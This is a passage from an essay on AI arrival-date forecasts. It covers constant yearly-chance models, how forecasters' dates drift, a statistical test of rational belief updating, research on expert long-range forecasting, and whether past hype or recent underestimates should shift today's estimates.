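P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

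A 1% yearly chance adds up to 63.4% over a century. (People who simply add the yearly chances get 100%.)

A forecaster who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year has a median forecast of 20 years, because 0.966 to the 20th power is about a half. If 20 years pass without human-level AI and she still believes the chance is 3.4% a year, her median is again 20 years away. She would say 1992 in 1972, 2012 in 1992 and 2032 in 2012. Her opinion would have stayed the same throughout, even though she would seem to postpone the date each time it passed.

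Whether her opinion is still reasonable depends on how likely such a long wait would be if she were right. In that case, the probability of going fifty years without human-level AI is 2^(−50/20), or about 18%.

| Median wait | Yearly chance | Chance of no arrival in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 3% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 18% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 50% |
| 80 years | 0.9% | 65% |

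Anyone who predicted in 1972 that human-level AI had a constant median wait of five years was almost certainly wrong. The evidence against a constant median of 20 years is much weaker. Fifty years without human-level AI are 3.7 times as likely if the median wait is 80 years as if it is 20, so a person who thought these two equally plausible in 1972 should have given the 80-year median a 79% chance by 2022.

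If that person had only the continued absence of human-level AI to learn from, their predicted wait should also have grown, from about 37 years in 1972 to about 59 in 2022. A forecaster who repeats "twenty years" for half a century must therefore either be certain of the chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year, or have seen enough progress to offset its continued absence. I. J. Good's predicted wait did grow, from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970.

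### Three ways for a date to move

In the record, some series of forecasts kept human-level AI the same number of years away, some kept the same arrival date, and others moved the date earlier.

| Pattern | Change in the wait over ten years | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Constant years ahead | None | Public statements in the MIRI database, mostly from the 1990s to 2012 |
| Constant date | Ten years shorter | AI Impacts' HLMI date from 2016 to 2022 (2061 to 2060); Metaculus's strong AGI question from spring 2023 to July 2026 (October 2031 to October 2032) |
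| Date moving earlier | More than ten years shorter | AI Impacts' HLMI date from 2022 to 2024 (2060 to 2042); both Metaculus questions from 2020 to 2023 |

The match with the MIRI database is loose, because different people made the early and the late statements. The small panel that Zhang's team surveyed again in 2019 fits none of the patterns, because its median predicted wait for human-level AI had grown.

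Keeping the same predicted date makes sense for someone who thinks human-level AI is very unlikely now and will become likely later, for instance once computers are powerful enough. She learns almost nothing when it doesn't arrive in the early years, because she didn't expect it to. AI researchers seem to think partly in this way. In 2023, their median fixed-years answers for HLMI were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. These imply a chance of about 1% a year in the first decade, 2.5% in the second and 1.7% after that. The figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers, but the implied chance isn't constant.

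The passing of time alone can only push a forecast's median date later. If the date moves earlier, the forecasters must have seen new evidence that AI will arrive sooner, or decided that their old forecast was wrong.

### When is a change of mind a mistake?

Forecasters who keep moving their median dates in one direction may be making no error, although critics of AI forecasting sometimes object that they can't be reasoning well. The forecaster with the 3.4% yearly chance, for example, knows that her median will be a year later next year if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then.

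The rule is stricter for a question with a yes-or-no answer and a fixed deadline, such as whether HLMI will exist by the end of 2047. A coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, can't expect her estimate to rise on average. If she did, she would have reason to raise it today.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains why this doesn't rule out every predictable change in confidence. Suppose you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper. You can be 99% sure that your confidence will rise, but only by one point. There is also a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

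By the same rule, a coherent forecaster can believe there is at most a 50% chance that her probability will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule into a test that needs no knowledge of what the forecaster saw. They measure how much she changed her mind by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, the two must balance on average:

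expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

Their example is a bet that two fair coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is ¼ × ¾, or 3/16.

| Coins | Probability after each toss | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

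The four sums average 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed. This equality holds on average for any kind of evidence. If a probability moves from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q), which averages zero because the expected value of p − q is zero.

Someone who repeatedly changes her mind by large amounts without becoming more certain will fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people revised their forecasts 20% too much, and those who made large revisions on one question tended to do so on others. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

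The test can be applied to a list of predicted years only after they are converted into probabilities that human-level AI will arrive by one fixed deadline. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of revised expected values, however wild, could come from a perfectly rational person, because an outsider doesn't know how wide a range of values she thought possible.

### Does the shortening since 2022 fail the test?

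The AI Impacts surveys can be converted in this way with the simple curve used earlier for three imaginary respondents, F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the median wait.

| Survey | Median HLMI date | Approximate chance of HLMI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 38% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 50% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 59% |

The 18-year shift in the date looks much less dramatic when expressed as a rise in probability from 37% to 59%. A coherent forecaster at 37% could have had up to a 63% chance (37 divided by 59) of reaching 59% at some point, so the rise is at most moderately surprising.

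The squared changes since 2016 add up to about 0.025, while the uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.236 to 0.242. Uncertainty didn't fall by the same amount as the squared changes, but the two only have to match on average over many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their standard version of the test unless the total movement in the data is at least 3, more than a hundred times the movement in these surveys. Each survey also had different respondents, so the figures don't track any one person's opinion.

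More surveys would hardly help, because this test is poor at detecting a steady drift in one direction. If the surveyed probability kept rising to 100%, the squared changes would still add up to less than a half. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests would detect such a drift better. The obvious one is to check whether probabilities rise more than they should across many unrelated questions, but human-level AI is only one question.

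Sarma and colleagues regard the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. This agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one method produced the shift, but the people behind all these forecasts saw the same language models at about the same time. If a thousand forecasters give rain a 10% chance and it rains, we can't tell from that one day whether they were biased or just unlucky, and the same is true of a single surprise shared by AI forecasters.

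The best argument that the forecasts were biased is that they kept moving in the same direction. The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation. It found in an experiment that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, and it found the same pattern in betting and financial markets. If GPT-4 was strong evidence, researchers may have moved their dates too little in 2023 and had to catch up afterwards. Overreaction to weak evidence might also explain some of the swings in Metaculus's strong question since early 2025. Nobody has tested either explanation on AI forecasts.

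A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that even rational people can revise in the same direction many times while learning about something that changes slowly, and that economists have discussed this in connection with interest rates. Suppose the pace of AI progress doubled in 2024, but each year's results are too noisy to prove it. A careful forecaster will raise her estimate of the pace a little every year. In hindsight her revisions all go in the same direction, although she could not have known at the time that the next one would.

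Carlsmith suspects that his own revisions were less justified. They concerned the risk of catastrophe from AI rather than its arrival date. In 2021 he put that risk at 5% by 2070, and he soon more than doubled the figure. He had already expected AI to improve quickly, so the new models should not have changed his estimate much, but he found them more alarming in use than in the abstract.

His remedy is to imagine the evidence in advance. In one example, a person is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. She would put the risk at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. People often give a much lower number because they don't really imagine the model being that capable. The same calculation works for the chance of human-level AI by a given year. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint when he expressed surprise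 at how many minds METR's report had changed.

Even a proven failure of the test would discredit the old forecast more than the new one. Carlsmith warns against holding a new estimate down to stay consistent with an earlier one, and thinks it is better to say "oops" if the earlier number was simply wrong.

### How far ahead can experts see?

Research on expert judgement gives some idea of how much to trust long-range forecasts. Kahneman, a psychologist known for exposing bad intuitions, and Klein, a psychologist known for studying good ones, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them. Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects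 it. A trader who picks shares doesn't, because any public clue to a share's future would already be in its price.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone's intuition is reliable, since a wrong hunch feels much like a right one. Kahneman and Klein also think most professionals have real skill in some of their tasks and little in others. That probably applies to AI researchers, who can practise predicting next year's benchmark scores but not the arrival of human-level AI.

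Kahneman and Klein went further on long-term political forecasting, calling it "simply impossible". They relied on a large study that Philip Tetlock published in 2005, in which experts did no better than well-informed newspaper readers. But *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that "long-term" in that study usually meant three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock and colleagues say the study had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

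In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to borders. By 2022 his team could score all of these answers.

| Topic | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

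The nuclear specialists clearly beat the other forecasters, and their longer-range forecasts also beat a rule that predicts no change. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, reports that the nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts ranked a country that went nuclear above one that didn't about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for generalists. It adds that the questions were probably fairly easy.

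These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but they offer little support for forecasts of human-level AI. Only 13 people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the team deliberately chose things that change slowly. The nuclear specialists' main advantage was telling likely countries from unlikely ones. They could study earlier nuclear powers to learn what they had in common, whereas human-level AI has no earlier cases and no list of candidates to rank.

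Muehlhauser had looked for a study that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but every one he found had serious flaws. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, someone predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without saying what would qualify. Few forecasters said how confident they were, which matters because being right half the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence but bad for someone who claimed 90%. There is usually no simple prediction rule to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell whether the correct ones were hard to get right.

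He also notes that most questions in Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, covered one to six months. That project produced the first superforecasters, so they earned their reputation on much shorter-term questions than the ones they are asked about AGI.

### Should past hype make today's dates later?

In a 2016 study, Muehlhauser examined the view that because AI has been hyped so often, people should expect current forecasts to be too early as well. The strongest evidence for this view is how the pioneers reasoned. Many of them believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that when he arrived at MIT as a student in 1974, its AI laboratory was growing explosively and general intelligence seemed close. A few years later, he said, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to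 be just that". Forecasters who now extrapolate from benchmark scores could be making the same mistake.

But AI researchers noticed that their early hype had failed, and the median answer in the 1972 poll was already about fifty years. Discounting today's surveys for hype would require evidence that today's respondents are as optimistic as the pioneers were, but in 2016 respondents put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away.

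The discount should also be modest. Fifty years without human-level AI is less than four times as likely under an 80-year median as under a 20-year one, and the improvement in AI systems since then is evidence to weigh against that. Several teams in the 2022 persuasion tournament cited the poor record of AI forecasts as a reason for late dates, and the superforecasters badly underestimated AI's chance of an olympiad gold medal. Their caution about human-level AI may still prove right, but it didn't prevent errors on the questions that have resolved.

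The comparison with chess is harder to dismiss, because anyone can make the same mistake in reasoning. Current models can do many more things than a chess program, which weakens the comparison. But it still applies, because even a broad set of tests can leave out the hardest parts of ordinary work.

### Should recent underestimates make them earlier?

If forecasters habitually underestimate AI, a reader could make the opposite correction and improve on their dates by subtracting a few years. Paid forecasters, superforecasters and AI experts have all predicted benchmark scores that were too low, sometimes by a wide margin, and the survey dates have moved earlier in each round since 2016.

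Correcting forecasts for a habitual error works only if forecasters really have the habit and still have it now. Researchers got the overall pace of the 2016 milestones about right, and the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Many of the failed benchmark forecasts also share a cause, and all of them concern tests. A forecaster can underestimate how fast scores will rise and still overestimate how much those scores mean.

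The two corrections can therefore both be justified. The time remaining depends on how much is left to do and how fast the work goes:

years remaining = work remaining ÷ work done per year

The pioneers mainly underestimated how much work remained, while recent forecasters have mainly underestimated the pace of progress. If today's forecasters underestimate both by half, the two errors cancel and their dates are right. Benchmarks provide a fairly good check on the pace, but nobody has a comparable measure of the remaining work.

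A reader who subtracts years also risks counting the same surprise twice. The researchers who answered in December 2024 had already seen models do far better on mathematics and programming than people had expected in 2022, and their date of 2042 presumably reflects that. Only surprises since then, such as the olympiad gold medal, are a reason to choose an earlier date.
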